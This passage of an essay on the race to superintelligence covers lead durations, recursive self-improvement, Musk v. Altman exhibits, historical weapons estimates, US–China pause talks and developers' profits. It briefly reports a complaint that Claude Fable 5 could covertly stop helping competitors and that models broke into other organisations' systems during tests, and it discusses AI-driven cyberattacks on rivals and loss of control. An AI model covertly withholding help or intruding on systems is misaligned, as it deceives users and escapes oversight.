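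Leaks, by contrast, shorten the follower's delay. If the follower learned of each discovery within a month, through a departing employee, a published paper or a spy, the leaks and the limit on computing power would together reduce the gap to 3.6 months, barely more than the leader started with.

Followers can also learn from a leader's products through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This works only while outsiders can use the stronger model. A leader could keep its best AI for its own research, but it would give up sales and perhaps the money for its next data centre. In safety documentation quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic says it has introduced a new measure because recent models can "accelerate their own development". Willison also highlights a complaint by another programmer, Jonathon Ready, that Claude Fable 5 could stop helping competitors without their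 knowing.

### What makes an advantage decisive

A lead becomes a decisive advantage when its holder can stop every rival, including governments, from catching up or resisting. A company could have far better AI than anyone else and still fall well short of that.

To take everything, the first developer to reach superintelligence would need enough time to use its AI before rivals caught up. It would also need a way to use that intelligence to gain power over factories, weapons or other people's computers, and security good enough to prevent theft. It would have to keep the AI under its control the whole time. Other states would also have to not interfere, but Katzke and Futerman argue, as described earlier, that a rival who foresaw such an advantage would have good reason to attack the data centres first.

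The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* calls these weapons a binary technology, because a country without them has no slightly worse version to fall back on. They helped win a world war, but they did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A three-month lead in AI is much shorter than that four-year monopoly. Anthropic concedes that recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how industry produces things, and that learning what a drug does over decades would still take decades, no matter how intelligent the AI.

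Cyberattacks are a more plausible route, since they need no factories. An AI that could easily break through anyone's defences might disable rival data centres within days. But the leading company would have to be willing to attack its competitors and foreign powers, and its government would have to allow it.

Control is probably hardest in the cases where winning brings the most power. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that an AI that jumps overnight from slightly above human level to godlike powers gives its developers no chance to find and fix mistakes along the way. If so, a leader can't estimate the value of winning and the chance of control separately and then multiply them. Suppose a sudden jump and gradual progress are equally likely. Winning with control is worth 100 after a jump and 20 after gradual progress, while the chance of control is 20% after a jump and 90% after gradual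 progress. Multiplying the two averages gives 33 (60 × 0.55), which is too high because control is least likely when winning is worth the most. The correct figure is 19, the average of 20 (100 × 0.2) and 18 (20 × 0.9).

Even a decisive advantage would not necessarily set R to 0. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that superintelligence could create so much wealth that any winner who was not actively cruel would let everyone live well. The winner might therefore take all the power but not all the benefit. A developer who wants power for its own sake would still lose nearly everything by coming second, but one who mainly wants cures and prosperity would not.

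### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's early lead with ChatGPT did not last. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open model four months later. By May 2026 OpenAI was "playing catch-up" with Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

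Google's year shows how quickly positions can change. Early in 2026, its Gemini 3.1 Pro debuted at the top of a widely used index of AI capability, four points ahead of its closest competitor, according to FutureSearch. In April it shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Both rivals then released stronger models, and Google fell out of the top 15. When Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini Is Cooked But GCP Is Cooking* put Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again at zero.

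Within two months Google had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place outright on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead again, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google had therefore lost first place, regained it and lost it again in about seven months.

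This is good evidence that leads in released models are short. It is weaker evidence about unreleased models, since a developer can hold back its best model for months. Carbon also led by only one or two points, so a slightly different mix of tests might have put another company first. And Google's recovery doesn't show that a poorer company could do the same, since Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

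It also doesn't refute Anthropic's 2023 prediction, because Google had trained some of the best models of 2025 and early 2026. Companies outside the leading three provide a better test of the prediction. Artificial Analysis found that on the day Carbon took first place, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both beat it on a benchmark of office-style knowledge work. That is one benchmark out of many, and the "subsequent cycles" in the prediction have barely begun, but no company looks too far ahead to catch yet.

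The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail the American frontier by some months. If a leader withdrew its models, the effect on this gap would depend heavily on how much distillation has helped to narrow it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

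If the official is right, Chinese developers are close partly because American companies sell access to their best models, and a leader could widen the gap by ending those sales, though by less if the other two are right. US officials have an interest in crediting Chinese progress to copying, and people close to the developers have an interest in downplaying copying. The Kimi result fits the second view slightly better, because a model that only imitated others would be less likely to beat so many of them.

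Leading developers also reach some results at nearly the same time. On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Two companies would be unlikely to solve it in the same week if one were years ahead in mathematics. But the release date doesn't show when each model found its proof, and it probably makes the companies look closer than they were, because a company that hears of a rival's proof has a reason to publish its own at once.

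### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Google DeepMind looked for signs of the feedback loop in its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning the research process as a whole had not become much faster. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

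The News International reports that the share of Google's code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Amdahl's law can explain how AI could do this much of the programming without speeding up research much. If programming takes a fifth of research time, making it ten times as fast speeds up research by only 22%.

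Seven weeks after Argon's general release, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the lab's stronger position (reported in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

The two statements could both be true. Google's report covered Argon, and AI may have contributed more to the later models. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. Such help could contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up overall progress, if progress was also becoming harder. But Google also had different incentives in the two settings, because acceleration is a warning sign in a safety report but makes a company look strong in an interview about competition. The October finding deserves more weight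 because it rests on a measured trend.

Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that people tend to overestimate such gains.

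AI models have improved less at judging what to try next than at carrying out experiments. Anthropic chose 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People may therefore remain the part of the research process that doesn't speed up, at least for a while.

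If the outside estimate mentioned earlier is right and Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as last year, a three-month lead now amounts to six months of progress at last year's pace. If Anthropic alone had sped up, it would also be pulling away from Google by about a month of progress every month. The public record doesn't show that. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at less than half the cost per task. Either the leading companies have all sped up, or Google's spending is making up for the difference, or Anthropic's main gains are still unreleased.

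### Close races before automation

Believers in winner-take-all can fairly reply that nobody has yet fully automated AI research, so this record can't show how large the speed-up will be when somebody does. It shows only how far apart the companies are likely to be at the start. If research went ten times as fast, even a three-week lead would be worth about seven months of progress at today's pace. If it went a hundred times as fast, the same lead would be worth nearly six years.

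Experts disagree about how far AI will automate and accelerate AI research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers think fully automated research is on its way and could bring rapid acceleration, while others see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical of self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

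Even if the reply explains why the evidence so far doesn't count against the claim, it isn't evidence for the claim. A leader who accepts it should be very unsure how large the speed-up will be, rather than confident that the winner will take everything. The close race also weakens the selfish case for racing, because if first place changes hands every few months, no company can be sure of holding it when the threshold is reached.

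If a lead compounds, the gap between the best and second-best developers should start to grow as AI takes over more of the research, before anyone automates it completely. By the time research goes three times as fast, a three-month lead should have grown to nine months of progress at the old pace. The clearest measurement would compare the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and track how much each improves with a fixed amount of computing power.

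If the leader's pace tripled on that measure and its capability gap kept widening over several generations of models, the feedback loop would be real. Leaders would then have good reason to expect a large gap, though they would still have to show that it would be decisive. If several developers sped up threefold but kept matching one another's advances within weeks, the winner-take-all view would lose most of its support. Public rankings would miss the early stages because they leave out unreleased models. Google has published an assessment of its own pace, but outsiders could compare developers only if OpenAI and Anthropic reported theirs on the same measure.

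## How developers have judged their rivals

A leader who races to stop a rival from winning has to estimate how likely the rival is to win, and how much worse its victory would be than the leader's own. Companies rarely publish such estimates, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some private ones public. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying the nonprofit mission on which the three had helped found the company. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* covers the emails and text messages from the trial, which began in April 2026, and many of these messages are about Google.

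### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested that he, Musk and three other wealthy businessmen could decide in unclear cases how to use the technology "for the good of the world".

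Nobody has stopped AI since then, so the first part of Altman's argument looks right, although he did a lot to make it come true. In the email, he only asserts the second part, giving no reason to think that Google would handle AI worse than a new lab run by five businessmen. Musk has given one, saying that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough.

By February 2016 Musk was telling Brockman that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind victory would be terrible because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That same week he put the chance that DeepMind would create a "deep mind" within two to three years at probably more than 10%, and perhaps less than 50%. DeepMind didn't, but at odds below 50% failure was the more likely outcome, so the forecast was reasonable.

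In December 2016 Musk worried that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake. He was right that funding would be a problem, since Altman told him in October 2020 that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". But he was wrong that OpenAI could not catch up, as became obvious when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

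### The dispute over who would control OpenAI

In the summer of 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares, and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever about 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly.

Brockman and Sutskever did not believe Musk. On 20 September they wrote that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that they all feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also questioned why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and left the board the following February.

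The email exposed a weakness in the founders' case against Google. If the danger is that one person will control AGI, it depends on how power is divided inside the winning company, and the founders couldn't assume that OpenAI would be free of it. For Brockman and Sutskever, an OpenAI victory under Musk might have been little better than a DeepMind victory. They admitted, almost two years after OpenAI was founded, that they had until then "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because it had seemed hubristic.

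Later events give their worry some support, though no company's leader has yet been tested with a superintelligence. Musk now controls xAI through SpaceX. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he was back within days, and two of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. At the trial, Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

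### "Certain failure" and a chance of 0%

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, without "immediate and dramatic action", everyone except Google would become irrelevant. He was replying to Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for him at Tesla. Karpathy had reported that Google submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the next institutions submitted 20 to 30 each, though he called this an imperfect measure. He proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and rely on its revenue, and Musk agreed that no other path could "even hope to hold a candle to Google".

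Brockman replied to Musk the same evening that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years. This is a rare private statement about both c, the company's chance of keeping control, and how that chance compares with everyone else's. The forecast was far too optimistic. Five and a half years later, OpenAI was setting up its Superalignment team to work on the same problem and giving it another four years.

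Musk went further in December 2018, when he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it dramatically changed how it worked and what it could spend. OpenAI did so by creating a profit-making arm in 2019 and taking Microsoft's money, so the forecast wasn't flatly wrong. But Musk also wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Microsoft had put in about $3 billion by the time ChatGPT came out four years later, less than a billion a year. AP reported that OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026.

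The difference between 0% and 1% matters more than it seems to. If someone gives OpenAI a 1% chance of success and then sees evidence that is a hundred times more likely if OpenAI is going to succeed than if it isn't, they should raise their estimate to about 50%. Someone who starts at 0% should stay there, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

When Altman replied that OpenAI had a good plan but was too slow in carrying it out, Musk told him to "always overestimate competitors". This is bad advice in a race where precautions slow a team down, though it is sensible in most businesses, where a company that overrates a competitor only works harder than it needs to. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that dreads a rival's victory drops all its precautions once it is behind. If two such teams both followed Musk's advice, each could believe it was behind, and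 both would then drop all their precautions.

### Why the exhibits are a skewed sample

In May 2026 an advisory jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, so the trial did not decide who had judged their rivals correctly.

Lawyers chose the exhibits to win a case about a charity. They had good reason to look for evidence of greed, such as Brockman's private notes about his own wealth, and of quarrels over control, but little reason to show the founders calmly assessing DeepMind's safety work. Google wasn't a party to the case, so there is no comparable set of messages in which Hassabis assesses OpenAI. Many of the conversations also took place by phone.

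The messages were also meant to persuade. Altman's 2015 email was a pitch to Musk, a rich man who already feared Google. When Musk predicted certain failure for OpenAI, he was also arguing for a plan that would have brought it under Tesla. And the forecasts of failure became public only because OpenAI succeeded. If it had collapsed in 2019, Musk would have been right, but there would have been no lawsuit to reveal his forecast. The exhibits therefore can't show how often founders misjudge their rivals. They are better evidence of what these founders argued about, and the messages deal far more with whether Google would win than with how bad that would be.

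### How likely, and how much worse

The leader's view of a rival affects two terms in the payoff formula, w (the company's own chance of being first) and R (the value of a rival's controlled victory). Suppose V is 100, every company has a 60% chance of keeping control, and rivals would be five percentage points more likely to keep control if the leader stayed out. The table compares the gain from racing, w(cV − rR), with the loss from rivals taking less care, dR. It covers leaders who are either long shots or evenly matched with three others, and who think either very badly or fairly well of the rival.

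| | R = 10 | R = 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w = 2% | 1.1 against 0.5: race | 0.2 against 4: abstain |
| w = 25% | 13.5 against 0.5: race | 3 against 4: abstain |

Here the decision depends on the leader's opinion of the rival, not on the leader's chance of winning. For values of R in between, w can matter. When R is 60, for example, the leader should race only if the chance of winning is above 12.5%. But Musk's reasoning belongs in the top left of the table. In early 2018 he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, one that "just isn't zero", but he went ahead because he thought a Google victory would be a disaster.

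Musk's evidence for such a low R was weak. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told him in February 2018 that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". That July she passed on a rumour that some of Hassabis's staff met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they did not trust him. One of her two sources was Altman, who ran a competing lab.

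Hassabis has since signed the statement on extinction risk and said that he would probably support a pause if everyone else paused. He does not look like the obvious dictator described in the emails, though this doesn't prove that he would have shared power if DeepMind had reached AGI in 2018. For R to be 10, a rival would also need a decisive lead, as well as bad motives.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise depends on OpenAI's opinion of the other project, and a company that has spent years preparing to beat a rival may struggle to conclude that the rival deserves its help.

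### "Someone else will build it"

The founders of OpenAI wanted a counterweight to Google and created a second frontier lab. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff who disagreed with its direction left and founded a third, Anthropic, in 2021. Musk wrote to Altman in February 2023 that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026). The next month he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By then he had helped start two of the companies in a race he had wanted to keep Google from winning. Each new lab could honestly cite the existing ones as proof that the race would go on without it.

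A worried leader can justify racing on the grounds that someone else will build superintelligence only if that is nearly certain. For the gloomy leader from earlier, racing is worth 23.5 and leaving the field to a rival is worth 22.5. Suppose that holding back would be worth 56, the same as a coordinated slowdown, if nobody else then built superintelligence. The leader should then race only if at least 97% sure that somebody else would build it. Altman's "almost definitely" might just meet that standard. The more optimistic leader, who prefers racing even to a slowdown, doesn't need this argument to justify racing.

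Altman was probably right, at least, that someone would eventually have built very capable AI without OpenAI. DeepMind had been aiming at AGI since 2010. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Facebook and Baidu also had large AI laboratories. Chips were getting faster regardless of what OpenAI did.

But a leader who starts a lab affects when AI comes and how carefully people build it, as well as whether it comes. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed, but kept it from the public, partly because of worries about its safety and Google's reputation. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Google had opened Bard to the public. Anthropic also had a model ready in 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. These cases are some of the little real evidence about d, the extra care that rivals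 take when one fewer company is chasing them, and they suggest that d was above zero. The evidence is not strong, because Google also had a profitable search business to protect, and holding back a chatbot is much easier than holding back a superintelligence.

In the same 2023 exchange, Altman told Musk that "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you". He was trying to soothe an angry benefactor, so he may have exaggerated Musk's role. If he was right, Musk's estimate of Hassabis in 2015 led to OpenAI, and through it to Anthropic, and brought on the race of the 2020s sooner. By 2026 it is much harder for any one company to make that kind of difference. The argument that "someone else will build it" is stronger now than it was in 2015, in large part because people acted on it.

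### Four earlier rivals

Governments have had to make the same two estimates about enemy weapons, and historians can now check them against the enemy's own records.

| Soviet or German programme | What American officials believed | What was true | What corrected them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German atomic bomb | Until late 1944, that Germany might be close to one | Germany never had a working reactor | Captured papers, November 1944 |
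| Soviet atomic bomb | In July 1949, that a first test was likeliest in mid-1953 | The first test came in August 1949 | Radioactive dust in air samples |
| Soviet long-range missiles | In 1958, that there would be 500 by 1961 or 1962 | A handful of launchers in 1961 | Spy satellites, 1960–61 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Through the 1980s, that any secret programme was fairly small | Tens of thousands of people worked on it | A defector, 1989 |

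The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. A Nazi victory would also have been as terrible as people feared. But the estimate of Germany's chances of building a bomb became outdated. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and by early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were doing no large-scale work on one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. He got it that November, when an American team found the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg.

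By then the United States had spent most of the project's $2 billion. Rotblat left at about this time, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that American journals no longer printed anything about fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and written to Stalin. The Americans had begun the project for fear of Germany, but after Hiroshima it led Stalin to order a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

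The missile gap was a worse mistake, because the evidence for it was poor from the start. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts estimated how many missiles it could build with maximum effort, and many people took this as a forecast of how many it would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the official estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union had caught up by about 1970. Historians still argue about how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one.

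Some feared rivals turn out to be real. With help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years earlier than the CIA thought most likely. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and both countries signed the 1972 convention that bans such weapons. The convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly expanding its own programme. In 1979 a leak of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Some scientists in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

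Anyone who said in 1972 that the Soviets would not stop was therefore right, but that doesn't mean the United States should have carried on. It lost very little by stopping, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a second secret programme would have made an accident or a theft more likely without ending the Soviet one. A country that stopped short of superintelligence while its rival cheated might lose much more if superintelligence gave the rival a decisive advantage, and it would have no comparable deterrent.

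### China as the reason not to pause

China is now the feared rival, as Google was in 2015. In September 2026, Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In June, he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Developers have cited the threat of authoritarian rivals for years. In July 2017, Musk wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", which he thought might be another reason to give up the nonprofit structure. Brockman agreed and outlined a path that ended in a government project. In 2024, Altman argued in *The Washington Post* that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI, and Amodei called in *Machines of Loving Grace*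 for a coalition of democracies to secure the lead.

One of Bessent's claims is that China could win, which is plausible because its best open models trail the American frontier by only some months. But in November Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China can be that far behind in chipmaking and still have strong models, since its companies have also used American chips, bought or rented abroad, and have learned from American models. If he is right about the chips, a pause of a few months would be less dangerous than he suggests, particularly if the United States kept its export controls, which it tightened in the same week as his remark about chips.

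Another claim is that a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one. People who value political freedom have good reason to think so, given how China's government treats its critics. That treatment is a stronger basis for a low R than rumours from a coffee shop. A low r would need separate evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control. Their record has been poor. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, contrasts their recent efforts with an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer.

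She also reports quick changes at Chinese companies. Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept its strongest model closed. These steps show what the companies think they ought to be seen doing, and nobody can recall an open model after its release, however many tests it has passed. But models from four American developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so an American leader who puts r for China far below c for the home side should be able to say what the extra risk is.

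Another claim is that China "won't pause". Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what it wants from superintelligence, and the public evidence is mixed. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control" when he visited the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. The Chinese government published a version of its safety framework that month that lists loss of control as a risk, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to be careful, because it is obsessed with control and would not want autonomous machines to threaten its grip on power. She adds that Chinese officials publicly dismiss talk of existential threats as American fearmongering.

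A country that is behind would gain from a slowdown even if it didn't care about safety, so Xi's appeals are weak evidence that China would abide by one. Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of the Americans. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media attributed Washington's wish for AI talks to fear of losing the race. State media also expected further American restrictions and thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. A Chinese official could make Bessent's claim with the countries swapped and have as much evidence for it.

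### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times this year. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) concluded that their May meeting in Beijing had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the third meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

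They had less to announce after that meeting, held in Shenzhen in November. China's account, as Thorbecke quotes it, has one line on the subject. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

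None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so they don't test Bessent's claim. They do make it a little easier to test, because governments that warn each other about incidents and compare evaluation methods would already have some of the contacts and shared vocabulary needed to check a pause. The two governments would still need a way to inspect each other's data centres, and inspection is where the 1972 convention failed.

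Bessent may be right that China would not stop first. The United States would not either, but in a stag hunt both sides can refuse to stop first and still prefer stopping together. The important question is whether China would accept a pause that bound both countries and that each could verify, and the United States would have to offer one to find out. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If China rejected a serious offer, there would be better evidence for racing than there is now.

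## How much of the benefit a winning developer would keep

In the payoff formula, V is the value to a company's leader if the company reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it. V depends on how much of the benefit the leader would keep. Competitors, suppliers and governments could each take a share, and a leader who is already rich may benefit less from the rest than they expect.

Misjudging how much a winner would keep can change the decision to race. Suppose a leader would get 50 from the cures and cheap goods that reach everyone after any controlled win, so R is 50, and expects another 50 from being the winner, so V is 100. With the other values used earlier, racing is worthwhile if the company's chance of keeping control, c, is above 40%. If the winner would keep only a fifth of that extra 50, V is 60 and c must be above 67%. A leader who put c at 50% and expected to keep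 the full 50 would then race when they should abstain.

### How competition passes the benefit to customers

Suppose an AI can review a contract for $20 of computing power, and the review is worth $1,000 to a law firm. A developer with no rivals could charge close to $1,000. If a rival's AI does the job equally well, the two developers can undercut each other until the price is close to $20 and the law firm gets nearly all the benefit. The cost of training the AI doesn't stop the price from falling, because that money is spent whether or not the developer makes the sale.

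If the rival's review is slightly worse and worth $900, the better developer can charge about $100 more than the rival, or roughly $120. Its profit depends on how much better its AI is than the next-best one. An AI that transforms the world could therefore earn its developer rather little if a competitor had one almost as good.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus used postwar American data to estimate how much of an innovation's benefit innovators keep. When an innovation makes something cheaper to produce, a firm can pass the saving on to customers or keep some of it as profit. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports his estimate that innovators in the nonfarm business sector captured about 2.2% of the total benefit. They started with about 7%, and competition reduced this by roughly a fifth each year. If the benefit to society lasts and future benefits are discounted at 9% a year,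 that works out to about 2.2% over the whole life of an innovation. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

Nordhaus also applied this reasoning to the dot-com boom. Suppose productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If its entrepreneurs could have kept 90% of the resulting benefit, their companies would have gained about $6 trillion in value, close to the stock market's actual gain between 1995 and 2000. If they could have kept only 2.2%, the gain would have been about $150 billion. Investors may have correctly expected the internet to be hugely valuable but overestimated how much of that value its companies would keep.

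According to Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a blog post about the research, Nordhaus suggests that one reason innovators work for so little is that they are too optimistic. If so, innovators commonly overestimate V, and AI leaders would need a reason to think they are exceptions.

A winning developer might keep more than 2.2% of the benefit, because that figure is an average over many ordinary innovations, most of which rivals could eventually copy. The share kept by a developer with a lasting lead would not shrink by a fifth each year, and a developer with a decisive lead might charge whatever it liked. It could also keep its best AI to itself and sell the drugs or chips that the AI designed. If superintelligence were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, even 2.2% would be $220 billion a year, over three times what Anthropic currently takes in.

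### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's accounts show that it is growing extremely fast but has kept little of the money so far. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the figures for the third quarter of 2026.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
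| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter expenses include $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that expense, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than power bought on long ones. Price cuts on new models and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3%, between the two quarters. So far, competition for chips seems to have hurt its profits more than competition for customers has. Whoever owns something scarce that a developer needs can take part of the developer's gain, even if customers never get a discount.

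Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, to secure cheaper computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments not included in that total. Revenue was twelve times higher than a year earlier, so the commitments could soon be small relative to revenue. But if growth stalls, suppliers will have a claim on the company's money before shareholders do.

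Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. That makes self-improvement sound more like a requirement for staying in business than a prize. OpenAI's finances are harder to compare because it filed confidentially for its own IPO in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

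Anthropic's mission may also reduce what its shareholders get. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this leaves the company a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and how much the company would spend to reduce it. Money spent on the mission is a loss to an outside investor, but it may be part of what a founder who chose the mission wanted from winning.

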